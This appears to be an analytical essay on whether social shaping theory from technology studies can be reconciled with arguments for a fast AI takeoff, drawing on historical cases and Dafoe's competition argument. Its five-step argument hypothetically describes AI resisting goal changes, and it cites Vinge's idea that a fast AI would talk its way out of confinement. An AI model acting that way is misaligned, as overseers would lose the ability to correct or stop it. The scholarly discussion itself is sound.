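# Can the social shaping of technology be reconciled with arguments for a fast AI takeoff?

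## What social shaping theory and fast takeoff arguments claim

Social shaping theory is the view that social choices, conscious or not, affect both the design of technologies and the direction of innovation. It belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use science and technology in their societies. Arguments for a fast AI takeoff come mainly from mathematicians, philosophers and people who work on AI. The usual argument is that AI which helps build better AI could go from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability within months or less, too quickly for governments and companies to respond, and that people could then lose control of the technology.

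Social shaping theory and fast takeoff arguments both include claims of very different strength, and some of these claims are compatible. The two views seem to conflict because, if institutions, users and organisations steer what technologies become, it is hard to see how one technology could escape the control of all of them at once.

### Social shaping theory

Social shaping theory arose in the 1980s as a reply to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. People hold this view to varying degrees. An influential collection of essays, *The Social Shaping of Technology*, came out in 1985, and its editors restated their case in *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), written for the second edition. They pointed out that determinism combines a theory of society, in which technology causes social change,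 with a theory of technology, in which technical change is an independent process that acts on society from outside.

They gave the theory of society some credit. The historian Lynn White had traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a rider fight at full force without falling off, and so made it worth reorganising a whole society to support armoured horsemen. This may have happened among the Franks. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England, so other conditions must also have mattered, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. On this account, technology is one cause among several. They rejected the theory of technology outright, partly because of its effect on politics. People who think that technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it but not how to shape it.

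Much of the social shaping of technology is economic. Thomas Edison worked out what kind of filament his light bulb needed from the price of copper wire and the price of the gas lighting he had to compete with. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that prices and costs are themselves social facts. In the Soviet Union, planners set prices and rewarded managers for short-term output, so a manager who tried a major innovation took a large risk for little gain. States also shape technology, above all by paying for weapons. Writers in the field describe innovation as a garden of forking paths, where many points offer several routes that lead to different technologies and benefit different people.

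Two related approaches developed in the same decade. One was Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's social construction of technology. Its central idea is interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups see different problems and uses in the same artefact, so its design stays open. Their best-known case is the bicycle. The openness ends with closure, when the groups involved stop disputing a design and one form becomes standard. Closure does not require everyone to agree, since Russell and Williams (2002), in *Glossary*, also count cases where one group's interpretation becomes dominant. The other approach was actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed. It follows networks of people and things and gives both the same role in explanation.

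In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey calls the Pinch and Bijker approach strong social constructivism, because its followers decline on principle to explain a technology's success by its real properties. He calls social shaping a mild constructivism, because it accepts that technologies have properties and effects, and that nonsocial factors help to form them. MacKenzie and Wajcman chose the word "shaping" because "construction" suggested to some readers that nothing solid was there, whereas engineers shape "obdurate physical reality". This difference matters for AI because takeoff arguments depend on a supposed real property of AI research, namely how much further progress each advance makes possible. Social shaping theorists can take a position on that property, which strong constructivists have ruled out doing.

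The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1991 that constructivists explain where technologies come from but neglect how they later affect people, especially those who had no say in the design. Brey thinks most of Winner's criticisms concern the scope of the research rather than its method, and he notes that later studies paid more attention to consequences. The criticism is still relevant here because much of the takeoff argument is about consequences.

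The theory has had little influence on how people outside universities talk about AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes the US senator Bernie Sanders as its main example. Sanders describes AI as a force that acts on Americans from outside, which conflicts with what the article calls the reigning paradigm among scholars. Yet he also proposes a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy in response. His case shows that a person can easily combine a determinist account of a technology's origins with a firm belief that politics can change its effects.

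### The takeoff argument from Good to Bostrom

The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

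Good opened by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not writing a warning. He also attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often quote the passage without this condition, and so leave out the point that an explosion and a loss of control are separate matters.

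Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did quote the condition, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing side. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This sort of extrapolation makes social shaping theorists uneasy. MacKenzie and Wajcman open their essay with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the most famous case of a trend that people treat almost as a law of nature.

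Later versions depend less on hardware trends. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) put Good's reasoning into three premises: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. By "soon" he meant within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step.

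In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast the process would run. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question in economic terms. He argued that the answer depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional problem-solving ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. If returns fall steeply, the process stalls and life goes on much as before. If they resemble the returns the world economy has had from its discoveries, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If they are much higher, the first system to get them becomes far more capable than everything else.

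Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public. Brundage (2015) summarises the book's definition of superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom called the passage from human level to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Many writers now use "fast takeoff" more loosely, as here, for a passage of months or less. More recent work also no longer assumes a single program rewriting its own code. Recursive self-improvement now means any feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. An intelligence explosion is such a loop when it is strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*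 examines whether better software alone could cause one with a fixed stock of computer hardware. If it could, a shortage of chips would not prevent the explosion, and dangerous capabilities might appear before the world was ready for them.

### Speed, discontinuity and loss of control

Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", a phrase that runs together several things which can come apart.

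Takeoff speed refers to how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend in some measured quantity. Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity. If AI ability had been doubling at shorter and shorter intervals for years, AI might go from human level to far beyond it in only weeks and still follow the earlier trend. A discontinuity can also occur without a takeoff, if one invention suddenly improves performance and progress then returns to its old pace.

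Bostrom argued that AI might jump in capability if every component of human-level AI were ready except for one insight that escaped researchers for a long time. When somebody found it, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* rejects this as grossly implausible because intelligence has too many parts for a single insight to complete it and AI has a long record of steady progress. MacKenzie and Wajcman give a more general reason to doubt jumps. They argue that new technology usually comes from modifying and combining existing technology, and that even apparent revolutions turn out to have been long in the making. The jet engine, for example, drew on a long tradition of work on water and gas turbines. Their argument is much weaker against fast progress, since a long series of small modifications could happen quickly if machines were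 making them.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. A fast takeoff that produced Good's docile machine would not lead to this state. Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI, also wrote that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, and that the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Loss of control can also develop over decades through entrenchment, which Russell and Williams define as the process by which a technology becomes so embedded, through supporting institutions, infrastructure and mutual dependence, that people find it hard to remove, change or control.

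### The argument in five steps

With these things separated, the argument that worries people has five steps.

1. AI comes to do AI research. Good's reason was that designing machines is an intellectual activity like any other.
2. The feedback accelerates progress. Better systems do better research, and the returns stay high enough for the loop to keep gaining pace.
3. Progress outruns institutional response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that decisions would come on a timescale far shorter than human institutions can normally manage, with no time for long deliberation or for slow trial and error.
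4. The resulting systems act against their makers' intentions. Yudkowsky supports this with two theses: that a highly capable mind can have almost any goals, and that most goals give it a reason to acquire resources and to resist having its goals changed.
5. People cannot reverse this. Vinge thought physical confinement hopeless, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later talk its way out.

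The argument does not depend on a discontinuity, although one would make it harder for institutions to keep up. The steps are of different kinds. Steps 1 and 2 concern research, step 3 compares two rates, and step 4 could be true even of an AI that took fifty years to build.

Social shaping theory applies much more readily to step 1 than to step 2. In step 1, whether a company puts its best systems to work on AI research, and on which problems, depends on funding, rivalry and professional reward. Theorists of social shaping have long shown that supposedly natural next steps were not inevitable. In Germany, I. G. Farben went on from synthetic ammonia and wood alcohol to making petrol from coal, backed by a state that wanted independence in wartime, while Du Pont in America stopped short of petrol. In step 2, people decide how much money and computing power go into the loop, but how far AI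 improves in return also depends on algorithms and machines, and the theory does not imply that those returns must be low.

Social shaping theory has the most to contribute at step 3, because institutions both help set the pace of AI development, through investment, regulation and competition, and respond to it. A proponent of takeoff who treats progress as a given and then asks whether governments can catch up has already assumed technological determinism. However, social shaping theory gives no general estimate of how quickly institutions can act.

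Step 4 is partly familiar in STS. MacKenzie and Wajcman stress that technologies often disappoint the people who pay for them. The American military, for example, wanted smaller electronics but originally preferred a different approach from the integrated circuit. Social shaping theory does not address the further possibility that a system could pursue aims of its own. MacKenzie and Wajcman come closest in discussing actor-network theory, where they accept that the material world resists human will but leave open whether such resistance amounts to agency.

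The same gap reappears at step 5. Entrenchment explains why people may be unable to give up a technology they depend on, but it implies that they might succeed if they were willing to accept the losses. Yudkowsky was concerned that an AI might itself resist being stopped. He contrasted this with a pile of uranium bricks, which does not try to push a control rod back out when an engineer inserts it.

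### A weak and a strong social claim

The claim that society shapes technology can mean at least two things. The weak version is that if people had chosen differently, the technology or its effects would have been different. The strong version is that people can reliably stop or redirect a technology when they need to.

Studies of past technologies mostly support the weak claim. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) states it forcefully, calling technological change a sphere of contingency and conflict "in which nothing is historically necessary". But contingency does not imply control. An outcome may depend on thousands of choices even if no person or government can choose it. MacKenzie and Wajcman nearly say this themselves. They want societies to shape technology actively and democratically, but they also report that almost none of the cases they know of had a single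 dominant shaping force. IBM dominated the market for large computers, but it eventually lost much of its power because of the personal computer, whose development it could not direct.

Proponents of takeoff accept the weak claim. Vinge called the singularity inevitable if it is possible at all, but added that people are its initiators and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Yudkowsky thought that programmers could in principle choose an AI's goals, and he expected high returns on reinvestment to make the result depend more on policy. Evidence for the weak claim therefore cannot defeat the argument, because all five steps could take place even if investors, engineers and ministries had shaped every system along the way and each decision could have gone otherwise.

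The strong claim would defeat the argument, because reliably breaking one step is enough. The argument would fail at step 1 if people could reliably keep AI from taking over AI research, at step 3 if they could reliably slow the feedback until institutions caught up, and at step 5 if they could always regain control afterwards. Influence that works only most of the time lowers the probability of a bad outcome without removing it, and how reassuring that is depends on how bad the outcome is.

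Proponents of a fast takeoff disagree about whether society could prevent one. Vinge argued that it could not, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers left the possibility open. He listed disinclination and active prevention among the possible defeaters, and added that nothing within the study of AI could rule them out. Yudkowsky deliberately set the question aside. He wanted to avoid arguments in which someone dismisses an intelligence explosion because monitoring would prevent it and then, when pressed about the monitoring, replies that its failure would not matter because an intelligence explosion is impossible.

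## Case studies of how technologies took their form

Most of the evidence for the weak claim, that technologies could have turned out differently, comes from case studies. A researcher takes one technology, studies the years when people still disagreed about its design, and traces how one version won. The best-known cases concern bicycles, refrigerators and missile guidance.

### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, borrowed their method from the sociology of science. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so belief in X-rays, which exist, and belief in N-rays, which do not, call for the same kind of explanation. Pinch and Bijker applied this rule to machines, so they would not explain the modern bicycle's success by saying it worked better.

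The researcher starts by identifying the relevant social groups. A group is relevant if its members all attach the same meaning to the artefact. It may be an army, a company or people with no organisation. The researcher then looks for the problems each group had with the artefact and the solutions people proposed. A feature is a problem only if some group regards it as one.

In the early 1880s the leading bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Scientific American (1973) gave a sound mechanical reason for its shape. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. This was perhaps ten feet on earlier machines and almost sixteen feet with a 60-inch wheel. Most riders were "young men of means and nerve" who cycled for sport. Custom kept women off the high-wheeler and left them with tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told one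 young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Pinch and Bijker also include people who hated bicycles in their account, some of whom threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels.

The high-wheeled bicycle is an example of interpretive flexibility. Sportsmen saw it as fast and manly while others saw it as dangerous, so people wanted different improvements, either a still larger front wheel for speed or a lower one for safety. Manufacturers also saw women as future customers. In 1890 a reviewer at the annual Stanley cycle exhibition remarked on how many of the new low-wheeled "safety" bicycles their makers had adapted for ladies.

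The air tyre illustrates closure. Solid tyres shook riders badly on bad roads, and Rooney's *Good vibrations* describes one London firm's response in 1885, a bicycle with a sprung frame called the Whippet. Three years later John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre, also as a cure for vibration. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes on the case, records that few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. Its speed won them over. A newspaper article of December 1890, *Extraordinary Cycling*, recalled the storm of abuse that had greeted the tyre and credited it with a pace that cyclists had thought impossible a year earlier. So the groups settled on the air tyre as the solution to a different problem from the one Dunlop had meant to solve. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) notes that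 the complete design, with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres, took nineteen years to become standard.

The air tyre is hard to reconcile with the rule that a machine's real properties explain nothing. Cyclists changed their minds about what the tyre was for because it was faster, and even hostile groups found the racing results hard to dispute. This is less of a problem for social shaping theorists, who accept that machines have properties, than for Pinch and Bijker. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, also challenged the accuracy of the history, and Bijker and Pinch answered him in print.

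### Gas and electric refrigerators

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's essay *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum* appeared in the 1985 collection on social shaping. The hum comes from the motor that drives the compressor in an electric refrigerator. A gas refrigerator needs no motor because it uses a small flame to drive ammonia out of water. The ammonia cools the cabinet as it evaporates, then dissolves in the water again. American households could buy both kinds in the late 1920s.

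Cowan traced the electric refrigerator's victory largely to the companies behind it. General Electric, General Motors and Westinghouse could pay for years of development and heavy advertising. General Electric also sold equipment to power companies, so it gained when households used more electricity. Most makers of gas refrigerators were small, and only Servel competed on a large scale for long. Engineers of the time did not regard the gas refrigerator as a failure. The 1927 treatise *Household Refrigeration* describes sealed and welded units that could withstand 3,100 pounds per square inch, about fifteen times their charging pressure, and attributes stories of their danger to models from ten or fifteen years earlier. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) quotes a summary of Cowan's main point, that the world is full of "failed machines"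 that worked just fine.

A determinist could reply that the best technology wins in the long run, whatever happens in a particular market. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer first that the best machine for an employer may not be the best for a worker. Their second answer is path dependence, the economist Brian Arthur's idea that early events keep influencing a technology's development. People improve the technologies they use, and inventors work on the weak points of whatever is already widespread, so an early lead can turn into real superiority. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a clearly inferior design rarely survives forever, because the makers of a better one can sell it at a loss until it catches on. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept much of this. They think path dependence matters most where nobody can be sure which alternative is better, which is common with new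 technology.

If the gas companies had been richer, American kitchens might have had quieter refrigerators that ran on gas. But neither Cowan's history nor path dependence gives much reason to think that they would have had no refrigerators at all.

### Missile guidance

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines a case closer to AI progress, because it concerns a measure of performance that improved for decades, the accuracy of American ballistic missiles. MacKenzie followed guidance systems through successive generations of weapons and concluded that the improvement was not a natural or inevitable result of advancing technology.

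Missile accuracy kept improving because powerful organisations wanted it and paid for it. The US Air Force came to want missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required great accuracy. The US Navy's first submarine missiles threatened cities, and for years the Navy had less use for such accuracy. Airlines adopted related equipment for navigation, but once it could guide an aircraft across an ocean, they cared more about cost and reliability than about further accuracy.

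MacKenzie also emphasised how ordinary the process was. In a passage that Beauman (2020) quotes, he compares nuclear politics to the politics of any office, which outsiders find intricate and boring, and he criticises the prejudice that the real driving forces "must be grander things". MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 rocket but ended up with significantly different missiles. Expectations could matter too. A 1997 Books & Culture review of MacKenzie's later essays reports his finding that the laser gyroscope came to dominate aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy.

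The missile study gives good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a performance trend as a law of nature. It is much less reassuring to anyone hoping that AI progress will level off, because AI companies want more capable systems at least as much as the Air Force wanted accuracy. MacKenzie explains why the effort continued, but how much accuracy improved with each year of effort also depended on physics and engineering, and a history of the organisations involved cannot explain that part.

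### What the cases have in common

Robin Williams and David Edge reviewed such studies in 1996. They concentrated on British research and saw its diversity as a strength. In their account, the studies share the finding that innovation involves choices at every stage, many of them not conscious. Williams and Edge drew two lines of inquiry from this finding: negotiability, or how far particular groups can shape a technology to their own ends, and irreversibility, or how far earlier choices rule out later ones.

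In a separate paper, Edge started from the old linear model, in which research leads to invention, invention to production, and production to use. Drawing on cases as different as radio astronomy, missile guidance and robotics, he argued that feedback between the stages is normal. Economic, cultural, political and organisational factors enter through this feedback.

The social factors that shape a design can be very local, and can affect even a single ratio in it. MacKenzie and Wajcman cite Eda Kranakis's research on two early suspension bridge designs. James Finley, an American, made his money by licensing a patent to craftworkers who knew little mathematics. He set the sag of his bridges at between a sixth and a seventh of the span because that made their calculations easier. The French engineer Claude-Louis Navier wanted promotion as a mathematical scientist, and designed his bridge to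 show what deductive reasoning could do. Physical limits still applied, and some of Finley's bridges collapsed.

### Form and capability

These studies mostly explain why one design beat another. They seldom address whether a capability would have arrived anyway, or how soon. The takeoff argument depends only on the capability. If several designs could do AI research, knowing why companies chose one of them would be little help in predicting how fast the research would go.

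In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention must arrive once its component parts exist, so the boat and the steam engine made the steamboat inevitable. Their main evidence was the large number of inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that supposedly identical inventions often prove importantly different on closer inspection. Their reply is a good one about the form of a technology but a weaker one about its capability, because two quite different boats can both cross a river under steam.

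Paul Ceruzzi's history of personal computing, which MacKenzie and Wajcman chose as an exemplary case, has the same two layers. Hobbyists and members of the 1960s and 1970s counterculture wanted computers of their own, outside the control of armies and corporations, and they did much to make computing personal. Ceruzzi denies that the personal computer simply grew out of the microchip, but he accepts that progress in microchips, which the hobbyists did not make, was crucial.

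The choice of cases adds a further bias. Disputes between rival designs leave behind patents, advertisements and angry letters, and give historians a story with a turning point. There is much less to write about when a capability that many people wanted arrived through thousands of small improvements. Researchers who mainly study disputes will find that choice mattered, but will not learn how often it did across technology as a whole. The political scientist Allan Dafoe adds that contingency that is obvious in a close study can disappear over centuries and across many societies. A few scholars, including MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in their research on nuclear weapons, have studied capability directly, but the founding studies did not.

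### Consequences and excluded groups

In 1993 a leading journal republished Langdon Winner's 1991 critique of constructivism under the title *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. Besides his objections about consequences and excluded groups, Winner thought that constructivists miss deeper cultural causes and any dynamics of technology itself, and that they avoid moral judgement.

The objection about excluded groups has held up well. Bijker listed every group that historical documents mention in connection with an artefact. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that people may be so thoroughly excluded that no document mentions them, as has often happened to women, ethnic minorities and manual workers. Pinch, writing later with Ronald Kline, acknowledged this shortcoming of the original approach. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, proposed to address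 it with ideas from organisational sociology and political economy about how structures influence design.

Constructivists have also defended themselves. Brey reports Eduardo Aibar's reply that a researcher can study the "technological frame" (the shared knowledge, values and goals) of a group that nobody listened to. Bijker accounted for consequences by defining a technology's social impact as a change in some group's frame. For instance, when the parties in the American lighting industry settled on a bright daylight version of the fluorescent lamp, the groups involved had to adopt new theories, goals and practices.

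Brey thinks strong constructivists still have difficulty explaining effects that no group intended or foresaw. They attribute every effect to social choices, which seems to imply that society can control everything. A loss of control over AI would be an unintended effect of this kind, so anyone who rejected the possibility on constructivist grounds would be relying on a rule of method rather than evidence. Social shaping theorists avoid this problem because they do not trace every effect to a choice.

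Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system and supposedly built low bridges to keep poor and black people, who travelled by bus, away from Long Island's beaches. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story is not true. Designs can still favour some people over others, but writers in this field have sometimes relied too heavily on a single good story.

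### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the determinists and the constructivists. He studied large technical systems, above all electric power networks, in which machines depend on companies, laws, trained staff and one another. A young system is open to influence, but as it grows it acquires technological momentum, because investors have money in it, engineers have built careers on it and other industries have adopted its standards. A mature system therefore shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes used the idea to explain I. G. Farben's path from ammonia to petrol. The firm had chemists and equipment suited to one high-pressure process, and its managers looked for new uses for them.

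Hughes also described how engineers improve such systems by concentrating on what he called the reverse salient, a part that lags behind and holds back the rest. For example, power leaking between high-voltage lines threatened to limit long-distance supply. He thought most inventions probably come about this way. This helps explain why progress in a large system can look steady and almost automatic from outside, even though people are constantly choosing what to work on.

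Some constructivists came to a similar view. Bijker wrote that after closure an artefact becomes "obdurate", since people have invested so much in it that they cannot easily change what it means or how they use it. As with entrenchment, people could in principle overcome this resistance, but doing so gets harder over time. They know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to change, and MacKenzie and Wajcman admit that such effects are very hard to predict.

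### What the cases support about AI

The case studies are strong evidence that companies, customers and governments will influence which AI systems exist, what people use them for and whose complaints lead to changes. They also give good reason to doubt claims that today's dominant design is the only possible one. This is mainly relevant to step 1 of the takeoff argument, in which AI starts doing AI research.

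The studies contain little evidence about how capable AI can become or how fast. None of the founding cases involves a technology that took over the work of improving itself. People designed each improvement to the bicycle, so we cannot use its history to estimate the returns from self-improvement. MacKenzie's later research on high-speed trading covers machines that act faster than people can follow, but it concerns how fast they operate more than how fast they are developed.

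Much of the social shaping in these cases also depended on slow exchanges between makers and users. Over nineteen years, cyclists could ride a machine, dislike something about it, complain and wait for manufacturers to respond, and women, who had not been part of the original market, could become customers. If AI systems went through several generations in a few months, most users would never get to know one version before the next replaced it. During that period, the technology would be shaped mainly by people inside the AI companies, together with any officials who had secured powers over those companies beforehand.

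## How competition can produce a path that nobody chose

Countries with very different governments and beliefs have ended up with much the same railways, power stations and weapons. Studies of bicycles and refrigerators do not explain this similarity, which Allan Dafoe attributes to rivalry. A country or company that turns down a useful technology may lose to one that accepts it, so the choices that last vary much less than those people initially make.

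### Dafoe's defence of determinism

In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe (2015) first examined how scholars use the term. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading STS journals and took the twenty highest-ranked works from each, sixty in all. He concluded that it is mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. This finding about usage does not settle whether determinist claims are false.

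Dafoe proposed treating determinism as a matter of degree. Scholars differ on how far technology develops independently of what people want and how strongly it shapes society. Constructivists are at one end of this scale and strict determinists at the other. Hughes's idea of technological momentum falls between them.

He also argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one army for ten years may find that a general's prejudice kept firearms out of it. Another historian, who compares all the armies of a continent over three centuries, may find that every army either adopted firearms or disappeared, so the general's choice made almost no difference in the long run.

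### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe uses military-economic adaptationism to explain how free choices at the small scale could add up to a fixed path at the large scale. This is the thesis that military and economic competition pushes societies towards the same technologies whatever their members prefer. As in natural selection, nobody has to intend the result.

The process starts with variation, as rulers, engineers and customers make many small choices for reasons as different as religion, fashion and professional pride. Some of these choices happen to make a society richer or stronger in war. Selection follows when a stronger state conquers a weaker one, when a producer with lower prices bankrupts its competitors, or when people see the danger in time and copy their rivals. After many rounds, the survivors share the traits that bring wealth and power, though they may differ greatly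 in other ways.

Copying under threat is the most interesting of these routes because it involves deliberate choice. Stalin told his country in 1931 that it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten. "Either we do it, or we shall go under," he said. Milner and Solstad quote the speech in *Technological Change and the International System* as an example of how leaders respond to foreign pressure. Soviet officials chose which factories to build, but they did so under a threat they could not simply decide to remove.

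Competitive selection is weak where a technology brings little military or economic advantage, or where two designs work about equally well. In the second case, competition may force people to adopt a technology without determining its design. A state with no serious rival can ignore this pressure for a long time, and rivals that have found a way to bind one another to an agreement can ignore it together. A small yearly disadvantage may take decades to ruin anyone, and until then people can keep an inferior technology because they like it. Most of the classic case studies concern short periods and modest stakes, so it is not surprising that they report so much freedom to choose technologies.

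Dafoe presents his thesis as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which factors other than competition can also determine which technologies survive. If those factors are users' tastes or professional rules, the outcome is the kind that constructivists describe. A theory this broad can easily become circular, with a technology's spread serving as the only evidence that it was advantageous. A proper test needs a measure of competition that doesn't depend on which technologies spread.

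### A statistical test

Helen Milner, a political scientist, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist, carried out such a test. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Most countries take nearly all their new technology from abroad, and established interests usually resist it, so the speed of adoption depends heavily on whether governments side with those interests.

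In their mathematical model, a government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, on a scale from 0 to 1. Established firms offer it money or votes to hold back, while consumers offer the same to go ahead. The country may then enter a dispute with another country, which it is more likely to win if it has more technology. Firms and consumers suffer along with the government if the country loses. A dangerous world therefore makes the government more willing to support new technology and gives the firms less reason to obstruct it.

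The pressure in the model is the ratio p/γ, where p is the probability of a dispute and γ measures how widely states differ in power. When states are closely matched (small γ), a modest gain in technology could well decide a dispute, but the same gain will seldom matter when a few states are much more powerful than the rest. The model therefore predicts faster adoption when power is more evenly spread.

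Milner and Solstad measured the spread of power with a standard index of concentration:

S = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here π is each state's share of the world's power resources, such as population, soldiers and steel, and n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. In their data it ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. They compared the index with yearly growth in the per-person use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to give it up, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

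When concentration was one standard deviation below average, use of the technologies grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent, or roughly 31 per cent faster. War, civil war and changes of political regime all had smaller effects. Changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. The relationship also became about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. We should expect this if fear of rivals is the cause.

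They illustrate the process with Sweden, where parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years and private attempts had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to a large public programme. Swedish politicians had long known that railways could carry troops, but they had become more worried about defence, and Johan August Gripenstedt, a leading advocate of the programme, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the country was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways. This case supports Dafoe's point about scale. Swedes could have organised their railways in several ways, and the state's leading role was far from inevitable, but going without railways had come to look dangerous.

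The statistical result is less secure than its 82,567 observations suggest, because every country has the same concentration score in any given year. The study in effect compares 188 years of a single international system, in which the balance of power shifted only slowly while many other things changed. Milner and Solstad still found the relationship when they analysed worldwide yearly averages, and it held up in many other checks. They accept that establishing cause and effect at this scale will always be difficult.

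A more important limitation for the takeoff argument is that they studied adoption. They found no link between concentration and the invention of the same twenty technologies. They also think their theory may fit less well for the most advanced technologies, such as the machines used to make computer chips. Powerful states may cooperate to keep these to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited the spread of nuclear technology. Their study therefore gives some reason to think that rivalry will make governments quicker to accept AI, but no reason to think that it will make AI research itself more productive.

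### Moore's law

Moore's law concerns the pace of invention, and scholars have interpreted it in opposite ways. In a 2005 essay, *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, Ceruzzi, the historian of personal computing, treated it as an example of determinism. In a later IT History Society post, *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, he observed that the cultural upheavals of the 1960s had no effect on the curve. He admitted that historians of technology, himself included, find this unnerving. But he also wrote that he had been provocative in suggesting that social construction might be an emperor without clothes, and that he did not believe it.

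The historian Thomas Misa argued in reply to the essay that technical change is "a contingent construction shaped by political forces". In a later talk, Misa (2019) looked for a middle position, in which the economic and political structures of an era encourage some technologies and not others. He used Moore's law between 1975 and 2005 as his example.

MacKenzie and the sociologists of expectations, who study how shared forecasts guide engineers and investors, see Moore's law as a prophecy that companies fulfilled by planning around it. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* why companies needed a shared forecast. A new generation of chips requires tools and materials from many separate firms, which must start work long before anyone can make the chips. Moore's law gave these firms a common target, though none knew exactly what the others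 were doing. According to Mody, even chief executives had little freedom to depart from it, because they believed their suppliers and competitors would keep to it.

Gordon Moore and his colleagues encouraged this belief. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, the company he co-founded, could keep up the pace only if other firms developed the necessary materials and equipment. So Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the national and later international roadmaps that set the direction and timing of research. Forecasts of AI may intensify a race in a similar way.

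Determinism and the prophecy theory both lead us to expect a smooth curve. If each advance in chipmaking opens the way to the next at a steady rate, progress will be steady whatever people believe about it. It will also be steady if companies aim for fixed dates, spending more when the next step is hard and waiting when it is easy. The smoothness that troubled Ceruzzi therefore does not help us decide between the two explanations.

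A more helpful question is whether the curve was already regular before companies planned around it. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) provides some of the evidence. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975, which proved quite accurate. He revised the forecast in 1975 and later said he doubted that anybody had been planning their business around it, so the prophecy theory can hardly explain progress in those years.

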